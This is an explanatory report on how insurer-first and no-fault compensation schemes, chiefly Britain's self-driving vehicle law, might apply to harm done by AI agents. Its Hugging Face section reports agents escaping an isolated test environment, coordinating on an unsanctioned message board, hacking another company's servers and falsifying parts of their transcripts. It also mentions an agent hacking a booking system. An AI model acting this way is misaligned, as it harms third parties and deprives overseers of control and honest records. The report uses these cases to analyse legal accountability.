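# Insurer-first and no-fault compensation for harm caused by AI agents

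## Compensation, deterrence and the problem of AI agents

Insurer-first and no-fault compensation are ways of paying people harmed in accidents without first settling who was to blame. Under an insurer-first regime, which Britain has chosen for self-driving vehicles, an insurer pays the victim without proof of fault and may then recover the money from whoever is legally responsible. Under a no-fault scheme, such as New Zealand's public accident scheme, a fund or insurance system pays for a defined kind of injury regardless of fault, usually in place of a lawsuit. Americans are now disputing who should pay for harm done by AI, and both designs are possible models for AI agents. The main uncertainty is whether they would give the companies that build agents more or less reason to make them safe.

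An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions itself, with little or no human approval of each step. The developer is the company that builds the model or agent, comparable to a vehicle's manufacturer. The deployer is the person or business that puts the agent to work, comparable to a vehicle's owner or operator.

Two invented cases illustrate different kinds of harm. In Case A, a company uses an agent to run its warehouse equipment, and a machine under the agent's control injures a visitor. In Case B, a business uses an agent for a computing task, and the agent deletes another company's records, causing that company to lose £100,000. Each case has a developer, a deployer, an insurer and a victim. Accident law developed around harm like that in Case A. Unless a court counts deleted records as damaged property, the £100,000 in Case B is a pure economic loss (a financial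 loss that does not follow from bodily injury or damage to the claimant's property), and courts compensate careless harm of that kind much less readily.

### Paying victims and discouraging carelessness

Accident law aims to compensate people who suffer harm and to discourage the conduct that causes it. A successful lawsuit does both, because whoever caused the harm pays for the victim's loss.

A scheme can compensate the victim without deterring future harm if the money comes from someone other than the developer or deployer. Suppose a public fund, financed from general taxation, reimburses the company in Case B. The company gets its £100,000 quickly and has no legal bill. But the developer that sold the agent without a check on mass deletions pays nothing, and neither does the deployer that gave the agent more access than the job needed. A regulator or an angry customer may still give them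 a reason to behave differently next time, but the compensation scheme does not. Conversely, a heavy fine payable to the state might make every developer more careful but leave the injured visitor in Case A with nothing.

A scheme that pays generously can make both developers and victims less careful. A company that expects full compensation for lost records, for example, has less reason to keep backups.

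### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Negligence is the legal starting point for most accidents. In American law, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) write in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, it is a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injuries. To win in Case A, the visitor would have to show that the warehouse company or the developer failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. The visitor would lose if everyone had taken reasonable care and the machine had hit them anyway.

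Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports an analogy from Jack Nelson, chief information security officer of the software company Ivanti, who likened an AI company to a tiger owner who put no lock on the cage. This is negligence reasoning, because it blames the owner for the missing lock. Courts have traditionally held tiger owners liable for the harm their animals cause even when the lock was sound. American law also applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous activities", which carry a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care.

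Product liability, a producer's liability for harm caused by a defective product, lies between the two. In the United States, commercial sellers are strictly liable for injuries from the foreseeable use of a product with a defect in its design, its manufacture or the information that comes with it. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove the defect. For design defects, many American courts require evidence that the producer could reasonably have chosen a safer design, which makes the case much like a negligence claim.

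Courts could also treat the agent like an employee. Employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work, and Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend this rule to agents acting for their designers or users. The warehouse company in Case A would then be liable for the agent's wrongs much as it would be for a forklift driver's. Courts would still have to decide what counts as a wrong when no human committed it.

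For now, American claimants will probably have to argue negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, predicts in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts will not impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Calo adds that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. But nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care in building an agent.

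### How insurance moves the loss

Liability insurance covers what the policyholder owes to others, while first-party insurance covers the policyholder's own loss. In Case B, the deployer's liability insurer would pay if the deployer were legally responsible for deleting the records. If the victim had a first-party policy that covered this kind of loss, the victim's insurer would pay whether or not the deployer was responsible.

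An insurer that pays a victim can try to recover the money from the party responsible for the loss, through a recovery claim. The usual form is subrogation, in which the insurer takes over its policyholder's legal rights against that party, though British vehicle law creates a form of its own. Subrogation gives the insurer no better rights than its policyholder had. If the company in Case B could not have proved the developer liable, its insurer cannot either, and the loss stays with the insurer and the customers who pay its premiums.

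The recovery claim therefore matters a good deal, because it is how a scheme can pass the cost of an accident back to the company that could have prevented it. A scheme can pay every victim on time even while such claims are blocked.

Insurance also brings moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Insurers can counter this by rewarding care. Weil and colleagues note that motor insurers commonly offer discounts for safe driving, and they expect that premiums tied to safety standards could similarly encourage AI developers to take more care.

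A person or company is judgment-proof when it lacks the means to pay the damages a court could order, so the full amount does not deter it. A start-up with £1 million in assets can lose no more than £1 million, whether its agent does £2 million of harm or £200 million. Weil and colleagues give the extreme example of terrorists who use AI to build a weapon of mass destruction. The terrorists would be liable for the damage, but a court could reach few of their assets. Compulsory liability insurance gives victims an insurer that can pay them, up to the policy limit. Whether it also makes the policyholder more careful depends on how the insurer sets the premium.

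### Three meanings of "no-fault"

People use "no-fault" for arrangements that have little in common, including strict liability. Strict liability is not no-fault in the sense used for funds and insurance systems, because it still requires a defendant. The visitor in Case A would have to work out which company to sue, prove that its product or activity caused the injury, and go to court if it refused to pay.

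In several American states the phrase refers to a form of first-party motor insurance. A driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries whoever caused the crash, and in exchange the law limits lawsuits, typically to those over more serious injuries. This works for motor accidents because drivers both cause crashes and suffer in them, so the people who pay for the cover are largely the people who need it. Case A lacks that overlap, because the visitor operates no agent and had no particular reason to buy insurance against one.

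The most thorough arrangement replaces lawsuits with a fund. An injured person applies to the fund, which pays if the injury falls within its terms. The applicant does not have to identify a wrongdoer. New Zealand's scheme works this way and bars most lawsuits over the injuries it covers. A fund can raise its money from taxpayers, from an industry as a whole, or from individual companies in proportion to the harm they do, and this choice determines whether the wrongdoer contributes anything.

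An insurer-first regime fits none of these descriptions exactly. The victim receives money without arguing about fault, but the insurer may later argue about it with the company it holds responsible.

### Why claims over AI agents are hard

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) contrasts language models that produce content on request ("copilots") with agents ("autopilots"). In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves almost everything open, including which methods are off limits. Far more modest instructions can also go wrong in practice. Axios describes an Australian user who asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class; the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class.

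The outcome of an accident often reveals little about whose fault it was. Weil and colleagues distinguish harm from an AI system's lack of ability, harm from misalignment (the system is capable enough, but its goals conflict with the user's) and harm from deliberate misuse. Any of these could have caused Case B. The agent might have mistaken live records for duplicates, deleted them as a short cut to finishing its task, or followed an instruction from a malicious deployer. These would look identical to the victim. But Weil and colleagues expect liability for failures of ability or alignment to fall mainly on developers and providers, and liability for misuse to fall on the user, so the victim has to know what happened inside somebody else's system before choosing whom to sue.

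Axios lists four parties that may be responsible for the harm: a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. When a business builds an agent on an openly available model and runs it on rented computers, each of these parties can blame the others.

Opacity makes the choice harder still. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) compares conventional software to a vending machine, because the programmer specifies which response follows which input. A machine-learning system such as a spam filter derives its rules from examples, so neither developer nor deployer fully determines its behaviour in advance. Many legal scholars conclude that proof of causation fails. Herbosch disagrees, noting that courts already handle medical malpractice cases where nobody can be sure what difference the treatment made. He thinks tort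 law (the law of civil wrongs) needs targeted refinements for AI, not an overhaul. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that without examining the software.

Lior's argument is persuasive for Case A, where a machine that strikes a visitor has plainly done something it should not have. It helps less in Case B, because deleting files is an ordinary part of computing work, and a deletion does not show whether the developer built the agent badly or the deployer gave it the wrong permissions. To find out, the victim needs the agent's records, which the developer or the deployer will normally hold.

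### The break-in at Hugging Face

These problems combined in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them then joined the attack. According to Tucker, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked other organisations during testing.

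Nobody had to divide the blame between developer and deployer in this case, because OpenAI had built the agents and was also running them, but evidence was still a problem. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the agents' full execution traces, the logs of what they did, and that OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July. The independent investigators later saw more than a thousand transcripts and praised OpenAI's openness, but they worked on its premises and depended on it for data. They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale. The company in Case B could not count on being offered similar access. It could ask a court to order disclosure, but only after paying to start a lawsuit.

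Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on 31 July that the company did not want to sue OpenAI. He described it as a "tiny startup" of about 200 people without the legal resources or the will to do so (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*).

In September a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI for an order barring the company and its agents from unauthorised access to computer systems. It sought no damages, and Hugging Face is not a party, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). The complaint cites a California statute, AB 316, which prevents a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own, but a claimant suing in negligence would still have to prove that the company was careless.

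California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable", and a negligence claimant must also show foreseeability. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

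The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), objects to the public having to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. But the remedies the state seeks are aimed at deterrence. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta argues OpenAI is a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. If both suits succeeded, OpenAI could face court orders and a large bill without having compensated Hugging Face. At the end of July, Hugging Face was trying to negotiate instead. Delangue had asked OpenAI to commit $100 million in computing power to help its users build cyber defences, and said the two companies were having "good conversations".

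## How an injured person is paid under Britain's self-driving vehicle law

Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* sets up Britain's insurer-first regime for self-driving vehicles, which gives the injured person a claim directly against the vehicle's insurer. It has been in force in England, Wales and Scotland since 21 April 2021.

### Why Parliament made the insurer pay

A person hit by an ordinary car usually claims against the driver, and the driver's insurer pays. If the driver has no insurance or cannot be found, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays as a last resort. But the claim normally depends on showing that a driver's carelessness caused the accident, and a self-driving car may have no one driving it, or no one in it.

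James Goudkamp's *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* explains why victims would have fared badly if Parliament had left them to sue the manufacturer or the programmer. A victim might struggle to work out which company in a corporate group was responsible, and might then have to enforce a judgment abroad. Product liability claims in the United Kingdom are also expensive and rarely succeed.

The government also considered first-party insurance for both conventional and automated vehicles, but in 2016 it rejected this as "too disruptive and costly at this stage". The change would have meant rewriting every motorist's insurance before automated vehicles were on sale. In its consultation response, published in January 2017, the government instead promised "a step-by-step approach", according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

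Goudkamp, a legal scholar at Oxford, thinks the government paid too little attention to other options, including a public compensation fund and a rule that companies must arrange insurance before putting automated vehicles on the British market. He also points out that under the design Parliament chose, people who buy motor insurance in Britain bear the loss through their premiums unless the insurer can recover what it pays, even when a foreign company was responsible for the accident.

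Parliament also kept ordinary motor insurance's arrangement of one insurer per vehicle. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, the policy on an automated vehicle must cover both the liability of the person in charge and the insurer's own liability for the vehicle's driving. If there were two insurers, each would have a reason to argue that the other's policy applied, and the victim would have to wait while they resolved the dispute.

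### From the accident to the payment

Suppose a driverless taxi knocks down a cyclist, breaking the cyclist's leg and wrecking the bicycle. To claim under the 2018 Act, the cyclist must first show that the taxi is legally an automated vehicle, which under section 1 means that it is on a list kept by the transport secretary. The list covers vehicles that the transport secretary considers designed to drive themselves safely in at least some circumstances, and that may lawfully do so on British roads.

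Goudkamp reads the list as conclusive. On this reading, every listed vehicle counts as self-driving, including any that the transport secretary should not have listed, and an unlisted vehicle does not, even if it can drive itself well. The cyclist might therefore have a claim even if the taxi could drive itself safely only on dual carriageways and the collision happened on a congested city street.

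The taxi must also have been "driving itself". Section 8 defines this as operating in a mode in which no individual is controlling the vehicle or needs to monitor it, so a car that steers and brakes while a person has to watch the road does not qualify. Goudkamp thinks a car that has parked itself somewhere dangerous does not qualify either, because a parked car is not operating.

Next, the cyclist has to prove that the taxi at least partly caused the accident, and that it happened on a road or in another public place. This is much easier than proving fault, since the cyclist does not have to explain what went wrong in the software. Causation could still be disputed if, for example, the taxi had stopped and the cyclist rode into the back of it. Browne Jacobson's *Further debates on the Automated Vehicles Bill in the House of Lords* (2023) reproduces a proposed amendment that would have required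 courts to assume that an automated vehicle caused any collision with someone outside it, unless the insurer proved otherwise. Parliament left this rule out when it amended the 2018 Act in 2024, so the burden of proof stays with the victim.

The word "accident" could also cause trouble because the Act does not define it. Goudkamp imagines a car programmed to protect its passengers in an emergency, even if that means running down a pedestrian. If the car does so, it is debatable whether the pedestrian's injury is accidental.

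Once the cyclist has proved these points, section 2 makes the insurer liable for the damage. Goudkamp has no doubt that this liability is strict, although the section does not use that word. The cyclist can claim for the broken leg and the bicycle. If the cyclist had died, section 6 would have let the relatives claim as though the insurer had caused the death by its own wrongful act. The time limit for a claim is three years from the accident. For injuries, the three years can start later, when the cyclist learns the key facts, including who the insurer is.

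The Act does not cap compensation for injury or death. For property damage, it caps the insurer's liability for any one accident at the minimum cover required by the Road Traffic Act, which Goudkamp gives as £1.2 million. If the taxi had crashed into a row of shops and done £3 million of damage, the owners could have sought the remaining £1.8 million from others, because section 2 does not change anyone else's liability. The section does not cover damage to the taxi itself, to goods carried for payment, or to property in the insured person's care.

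A person sitting in the driving seat can also claim, whereas ordinary compulsory motor insurance protects everyone except the driver who bought it. The person in the driving seat cannot claim if they wholly caused the accident by negligently letting the vehicle start driving itself when that was not appropriate.

### Reductions, exclusions and uninsured vehicles

The insurer pays less if the victim was partly to blame. If a cyclist's claim is worth £100,000 but a court reduces it by 25% because the cyclist was riding at night without lights, the insurer would pay £75,000.

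That figure is awkward to calculate because courts normally reduce damages by comparing the claimant's fault with the defendant's, and here the defendant is an insurer that did nothing wrong. Section 6 deals with this by treating the vehicle's behaviour as the insurer's fault. Under section 3, the court must then apply whatever reduction would apply if the victim had sued "a person other than the insurer or vehicle owner". The section does not identify that person, and in some accidents there may be no such person. Goudkamp suggests the court might have to imagine a human motorist driving just as the vehicle did.

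Goudkamp calls these provisions "nothing short of an embarrassment". He argues that Parliament could have dropped the defence altogether, or based the reduction only on how far the victim fell short of reasonable care. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official bodies that review the law, agreed that the rules were complex but did not see an amendment as a priority when nobody had applied the Act to real cases. Goudkamp's objection to the drafting seems right, though it may not matter much to claimants. Judges have long experience of deciding how far a careless cyclist contributed to an accident, and comparing the cyclist with Goudkamp's imaginary motorist would be familiar to them.

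Insurers have little freedom to limit their liability under section 2. Section 4 allows a policy to exclude or limit cover when the insured person made or knew of software alterations that the policy prohibits, or failed to install an update that they knew, or ought to have known, was critical to safety. Even then, the insurer can refuse only the insured person's own claim. It must still pay anyone else who was injured, such as a cyclist, and may then recover the money from the insured person as far as the policy allows.

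Some vehicles belonging to public bodies or in the service of the Crown are exempt from compulsory insurance. If one of these is uninsured, its owner owes the victim the same compensation an insurer would. This rule in section 2 covers only exempt vehicles, so a private owner who illegally fails to insure is not liable under the section. Goudkamp describes the owner as liable whenever an automated vehicle is uninsured, which is broader than the section's wording.

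That leaves the victims of such owners dependent on the Motor Insurers' Bureau. When Goudkamp wrote, the Bureau had no arrangements for uninsured or untraceable automated vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on implementing the newer legislation, reports that the government is working with the Bureau to give victims of uninsured automated vehicles a route to compensation. Until that route is in place, someone hit by an uninsured self-driving car could be worse off than someone hit by an uninsured human driver.

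### Arguments over who was driving

Even a single insurer can have reasons to dispute who was in control. Goudkamp identifies two situations in which the insurer would gain by insisting that a human was driving. The first is where the victim would find it hard to prove that the human was careless. The insurer must pay regardless of fault if the car was driving itself, but the victim has to prove fault if the human was driving. The second is where the injured person was in the driving seat, because ordinary compulsory cover does not pay drivers for their own injuries. He says the Law Commissions appear to have overlooked this.

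Disputes are most likely over the moments when control passes between car and human. Better records would help resolve them, and the Department for Transport expects vehicles to log when they start and stop driving themselves and when a human brakes or steers. Obtaining those records is a separate problem, which also affects the insurer's claim against the manufacturer.

### Accidents outside the Act

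Goudkamp's most serious criticism concerns cars that do much of the driving but still need a human to monitor them. Suppose such a car's technology fails and it hits a pedestrian before the attentive human behind the wheel can do anything. Section 2 does not apply, because a car that needs monitoring is not "driving itself". A negligence claim against the human also fails, because the human did nothing wrong. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* gives the example of active cruise control that fails too suddenly for the driver to react. The law firm notes that the victim may be left with a product liability claim against the manufacturer, which the Act was meant to spare people injured by more highly automated cars.

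The way courts treat motorists weakens this criticism somewhat. Goudkamp himself explains that judges know insurers will pay, and have raised the standard of care so far that drivers are often liable for mistakes most people would make. A learner driver, for instance, must meet the standard of a competent one. A court might well therefore find that the human should have braked sooner. But a victim who relies on this needs a judge to find that someone was careless when they arguably were not, and the result will be hard to predict.

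The Act also excludes pure economic loss. A cyclist who misses three months' work with a broken leg can claim the lost wages, because they result from an injury. A café that loses a day's trade because the crash has closed the road cannot claim under section 2, as its loss is the same kind as the £100,000 in Case B. The exclusion is modest on the roads, because most of the harm people fear from cars is physical.

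### Victims favoured by luck

Goudkamp also objects that the Act treats the people it covers better than other accident victims. A pedestrian hit by an automated car can claim without proving fault, while one who suffers identical injuries from a human driver has to prove carelessness. Which kind of car hits someone is a matter of luck, and Goudkamp asks why the law should not look at something like the seriousness of the injury instead. A bystander who suffers mental harm from seeing a human driver kill a stranger normally has no claim, but Goudkamp thinks the bystander could recover compensation if the car was driving itself.

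One reply is that the unfairness will shrink as automated vehicles replace conventional ones. Goudkamp accepts this but expects the change to take decades. A stronger defence is that, without the Act, people hit by driverless cars would be worse off than people hit by conventional ones, because they would have no driver to sue and would face a difficult case against a manufacturer. The Act overcorrects, but the advantage it gives them is probably smaller in practice than on paper, because courts are so demanding of human drivers. Goudkamp's wider complaint, that separate compensation systems for separate kinds of accident are complicated and arbitrary, is harder to answer, and it applies equally to any special scheme for another new technology.

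### What the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 became law on 20 May 2024, after a four-year review by the Law Commissions. It deals mainly with safety regulation, which the 2018 Act barely covers. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) explain that the transport secretary authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring or controlling it. In judging this, the transport secretary must take into account a published Statement of Safety Principles, which is meant to ensure that vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

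Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how it drives. This will usually be the manufacturer or the developer of the driving system. If the vehicle can travel without a responsible person on board, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. The operator handles matters such as maintenance, insurance and problems on the road, and the Department for Transport compares the role to a bus operator's. One company may hold both roles.

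Some vehicles will still need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the vehicle drives itself, this person cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, but must stay awake, fit to drive and in the driving seat. Regulators can fine the responsible companies, order them to fix problems or provide redress, and suspend a vehicle's authorisation. Companies also commit a crime if they mislead regulators about safety.

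None of this replaces the victim's claim against the insurer. If a driverless taxi hits a cyclist after the new system begins, the self-driving entity may face a penalty, but the cyclist will still claim under section 2 of the 2018 Act.

Schedule 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will, however, change the wording of that claim. It will abolish the section 1 list, so that section 2 applies to vehicles authorised under the new system. The insurance test will be whether an insured person was using the vehicle, rather than whether the vehicle itself was insured. Most importantly, a vehicle will be "driving itself" whenever it is travelling with an authorised automation feature engaged, and the vehicle's authorisation will determine when a feature counts as engaged.

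This should settle some of the arguments Goudkamp foresaw. A court will no longer have to decide whether the car needed monitoring at the moment of the crash, only whether the feature was engaged. But the change does not help people hurt by cars that need monitoring. A feature can be authorised only if it works without human monitoring, so the failed cruise control stays outside section 2.

### The position in late 2026

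Most of the new system has not started. The government intends to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027, and the law firm CMS gives the same date for the authorisation regime. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until the Statement of Safety Principles takes effect, and consultation on a draft with ten principles closed only on 9 September 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that most of Part 5 of the Act, which creates permits for automated passenger services, came into force on 15 May. Applications for a pilot scheme for self-driving taxis and buses opened a week later.

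Until authorisation begins, the pilot scheme relies on the old list of self-driving vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires vehicles in the scheme to operate without a safety driver. Applicants must make the case for listing under section 1 and show insurance that covers the insurer's liability under section 2. In May 2026 the official page, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), still showed no vehicles.

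Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, with a safety driver behind the wheel. Uber's head of autonomous mobility said the approval process for removing the driver was "still playing out", according to Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets as Europe weighs more* (2026). Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) explains that Transport for London, the capital's transport authority, licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit in the driving seat, be ready to intervene and stay legally responsible throughout the journey. At that point, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process for driverless services.

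In *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) blames the delay on technical problems and on infighting at Transport for London, which must consent to a driverless taxi service. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found in October that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet launched anywhere in Europe.

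Section 2 does not cover the Uber and Wayve cars, because a car that needs a driver ready to intervene is not "driving itself" under section 8, however much of the steering the software does. Official guidance on *Automated passenger service permits* (2026) likewise does not class vehicles in trials with a responsible driver as self-driving. A cyclist hit by one of these cars would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim, most obviously against the driver, and the motor insurer would pay if the claim succeeded. If the software swerved too quickly for an attentive driver to react, the cyclist would face the gap Goudkamp described and might have to claim against Wayve or Uber instead.

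No court appears to have applied section 2. Goudkamp knew of no ruling on it when he wrote, and nobody can bring a valid claim until a listed vehicle is on the road. The first case will probably arise from an accident in the pilot scheme.

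## How the insurer recovers the money from the manufacturer

Once the insurer has compensated the cyclist hit by the driverless taxi, it can claim the money back from whoever was legally responsible for the collision, under section 5 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. To recover from the manufacturer, the insurer must prove carelessness or a defect, which the cyclist did not have to do.

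### The claim under section 5

The insurer can claim once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has fixed the amount it owes the cyclist. From then on, anyone else who is liable to the cyclist for the accident is "under the same liability to the insurer". In England and Wales, section 10A of the Limitation Act 1980 gives the insurer two years to sue from the date the amount is fixed. An insurer that takes four years to agree compensation for a serious head injury therefore does not lose its claim.

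Ordinary subrogation would put the insurer in the position of its policyholder, the taxi's owner. Section 5 instead puts it in the position of the cyclist, who has an injury to sue over. The drawback is that anything that would have defeated the cyclist's claim against the manufacturer also defeats the insurer's.

The section also limits how much the insurer can recover. Suppose the manufacturer would have owed the cyclist £100,000. If the insurer settled for £130,000, it can still recover only £100,000, because the insurer and the cyclist together cannot take more from the manufacturer than it owed the cyclist. If the insurer settled for £70,000 and then recovers £100,000, it must give the extra £30,000 to the cyclist. An insurer therefore cannot profit by pressing a victim to accept too little and then suing the manufacturer for the full value.

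When several people wrongfully cause a single injury, English law normally makes each of them liable to the victim for all of it, but a court can usually divide the cost between them according to their responsibility. Section 6 takes this option away from an insurer that has a claim under section 5. Suppose a human driver cut across the taxi's path and the taxi's software braked too late. Read literally, section 5 lets the insurer demand the full £100,000 from the driver, even if the software was mostly to blame. The driver could ask the manufacturer to contribute, but would have to prove the case against the manufacturer. No court has yet had to decide whether Parliament meant this.

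### Proving that the manufacturer was careless

In a negligence claim, the insurer has to say what the manufacturer should have done differently. Suppose the taxi hit the cyclist because its software did not recognise a bicycle pulling a child's trailer. The insurer might argue that the manufacturer should have tested the software with trailers, or should have acted on reports of earlier near misses. To prove either, it would need the manufacturer's test records and an expert on what other companies do. The manufacturer would reply that no test programme can include everything that might appear on a road.

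The insurer cannot avoid this work by treating the software as a careless employee of the manufacturer. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable under English law for what an AI system does, because the system has no legal personality and cannot commit a wrong. An employer is still liable for an employee who uses AI negligently, but that requires a careless human. Weil and colleagues thought American courts might plausibly allow vicarious liability for an AI system's actions.

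According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce does not see any of this as a reason for new law. It thinks judges can extend existing precedents by analogy and will find AI no harder to deal with than earlier technologies. That may well be right about the legal principles, but an insurer deciding whether to sue also has to consider how much it will cost to find out what the manufacturer's engineers did.

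### Proving that the vehicle was defective

Under Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, Britain's product liability law, the insurer must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The Act covers injuries and some property damage. The defendant is normally the manufacturer, but a company that imports the product into the United Kingdom can also be liable, which helps the insurer if the manufacturer is abroad.

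The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, including components, so a taxi is plainly a product but software may not be. SCL reports the taskforce's conclusion that the Act typically applies to AI only when it is part of a tangible product. Driving software already in the taxi when it left the factory should therefore count as part of the taxi. But Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* explains that the Law Commission has doubted whether the Act covers software by itself or companies that produce only software. If one company built the taxi and another wrote its driving software, the insurer might be able to use the Act only against the company that built the taxi.

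Recovery is harder when a software update causes the harm. Suppose the taxi was safe on delivery, and eight months later the manufacturer sent it a flawed update over the internet. The update may not count as a product under the Act. The taxi does, but courts judge its safety as of the time of supply, and the manufacturer has a defence if the defect did not exist then. The insurer would probably have to prove negligence instead. Since manufacturers will update self-driving vehicles throughout their lives, this could affect a large share of claims.

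A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. Sometimes the accident alone is enough to show a defect. APIL, an association of personal injury lawyers, discusses the taskforce's example of a fridge that catches fire and burns down a house. The exact cause of the fire does not matter. The same is true of an automated taxi that drives through a red light. Most collisions are less clear, because nobody is entitled to expect a vehicle that never crashes. If a child runs out from between parked cars and the taxi hits the child at 15 miles per hour, the court has to decide how quickly an automated vehicle should have stopped.

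One possible benchmark is the "careful and competent" human driver, which the government will use when it authorises vehicles. But the 1987 Act does not tell courts to use this standard, and it may not resolve many disputes. A vehicle could crash far less often than human drivers and still occasionally make a mistake that no human would make, such as failing to see a trailer in broad daylight. The manufacturer would cite the vehicle's overall record, and the insurer would cite the mistake. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) also raises the concern that the autonomy and adaptiveness of AI may make it hard for claimants to show what people were entitled to expect. APIL thinks the taskforce was wrong to expect few complications from AI in product liability cases, and predicts that claimants will find it harder to identify the right defendant.

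Even if the insurer proves a defect, the manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered it. Legal 500's *The Evolving Landscape of Product Liability Across the UK and EU* says this defence protects a producer when scientific or technical knowledge at the time did not allow it to find the defect. Whether the defence succeeds depends on how the court describes the defect. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The High Court rejected the defence, even for blood that no test could have identified as infected, because the risk that some bags carried the virus was already known.

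That ruling helps insurers because manufacturers know that software which learns from examples sometimes misreads unusual scenes. If this general tendency counts as the known risk, the defence fails, even if no test would have revealed the problem with trailers. A manufacturer would answer that doctors in the blood case knew about a specific infection, whereas all software sometimes makes mistakes, and knowing this doesn't help an engineer work out what to fix. The insurer's argument seems slightly stronger.

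Two further limits in the 1987 Act prevent the insurer from using it to recover some of the money it owes under section 2. The Act does not compensate damage to business property. If the taxi crashed into a row of shops, the insurer would have to pay the shopkeepers, but could recover that money from the manufacturer only by proving negligence. The Act also bars claims brought more than ten years after the product was supplied, and many cars stay on the road longer than that.

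### Proposals to reform British product liability law

Several of these obstacles may disappear. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and runs until 14 January 2027. Its provisional proposals would extend the definition of a product to software and AI systems, including those that customers download. This would cover the flawed update and make it much easier to sue a company that writes only the driving software. The Law Commission also wants more companies to be able to be held liable, including the UK authorised representative of a foreign business, which would give an insurer someone to sue in Britain.

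The proposals include a clearer framework for deciding what counts as a defect. They would also add a "risk-sharing mechanism" and a rebuttable presumption of defect in cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties", so the court would assume the product was defective unless the producer proved otherwise. The existing defences would stay, adapted for digital products, so a manufacturer could still argue that the defect was undiscoverable. The ten-year limit would start again after a producer substantially modified a product, and would rise to 25 years for harm that takes a long time to appear. Compensation would also cover lost or corrupted data, and damage to property used for both private and professional purposes.

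None of the main proposals is specifically about insurers. The Law Commission's terms of reference do list insurers among the groups that wanted reform, and say that insurers need a regime that lets them price the risks of new technology. Insurers would still benefit if it became easier for the cyclist to sue the manufacturer, because section 5 gives them the victim's rights.

The presumption of defect may be an exception. An injured cyclist cannot analyse driving software and would have a good case that the difficulties of proof were exceptional, whereas a large insurer can hire engineers. If the court considers the insurer's resources, it might refuse the insurer a presumption that it would have granted the cyclist. Section 5 suggests that the court should consider the cyclist's position, since the insurer is enforcing the manufacturer's liability to the cyclist, but clear wording in the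 new law would avoid an expensive argument.

The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate. The government plans to have the whole self-driving regime working by about the same time, so the first recovery claims will probably proceed under the 1987 Act as it stands.

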